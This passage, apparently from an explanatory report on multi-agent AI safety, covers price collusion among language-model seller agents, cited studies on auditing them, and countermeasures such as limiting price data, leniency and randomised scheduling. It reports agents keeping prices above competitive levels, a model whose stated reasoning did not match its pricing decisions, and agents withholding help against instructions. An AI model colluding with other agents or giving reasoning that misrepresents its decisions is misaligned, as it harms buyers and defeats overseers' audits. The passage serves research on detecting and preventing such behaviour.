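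Limiting what sellers know about one another's prices has shown more promise. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, restricting one agent's data reduced the overcharge from 22% to 7%. With GPT-5-mini, it fell only from 57% to 42%, so a more capable model may need less information to keep prices high. A public market can't hide much price information anyway, because buyers need to see prices to compare them.

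Audits are hard to do well. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models' stated reasoning with their pricing. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, but its reasoning did not match the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning matched best still charged more than the Nash price, so an auditor who looked only for honest reasoning would have passed it. Bichler and colleagues add that checking the prompt and the model is not enough either, because the history an agent sees and how often it acts also affect prices.

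An auditor could use Fish and colleagues' method to test behaviour directly, rerunning an agent from the same point with a rival's price cut inserted and checking whether it retaliates. Idowu and colleagues also list leniency for whistleblowers, a common measure against human cartels. An agent that reported its partners would go unpunished, so each partner would have a reason to report first. Neither proposal was tested in these studies, and leniency would motivate an agent only if it had some stake in avoiding the penalty.

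### Rules that leave nothing to trade

An alliance has little purpose if its members have nothing useful to give each other. In the queue for the shared computer, the scheduler could pick two of the three agents at random and give each of them ten consecutive cheap hours, enough to finish a job. Two jobs would always finish, as they did under the free alliance, but every agent would have a two-in-three chance of finishing, and no agent could move a friend ahead of a rival.

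Nobody has tested this rule with language-model agents. It should work whatever the agents' motives, even if nobody detects a secret deal, but it requires a scheduler that knows how long the jobs take and treats them as equally urgent. If one agent had a deadline that only it knew about, a trade could be better for everyone than a lottery.

Removing opportunities to trade favours also prevents beneficial favours, and some agents help too little even without such limits. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied tasks in which helping another agent neither benefits nor harms the helper, and found that some agents withheld help even when told to maximize the group's result. They also found that explicit procedures for sharing doubled the performance of the less competent models, and that tiny rewards for sharing improved the less cooperative ones. In *Lessons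 from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects a "difficult balance" between encouraging cooperation and avoiding collusion and conflict. A small reward for sharing technical information could improve a team's work, but the same reward for sharing prices would help sellers fix them.
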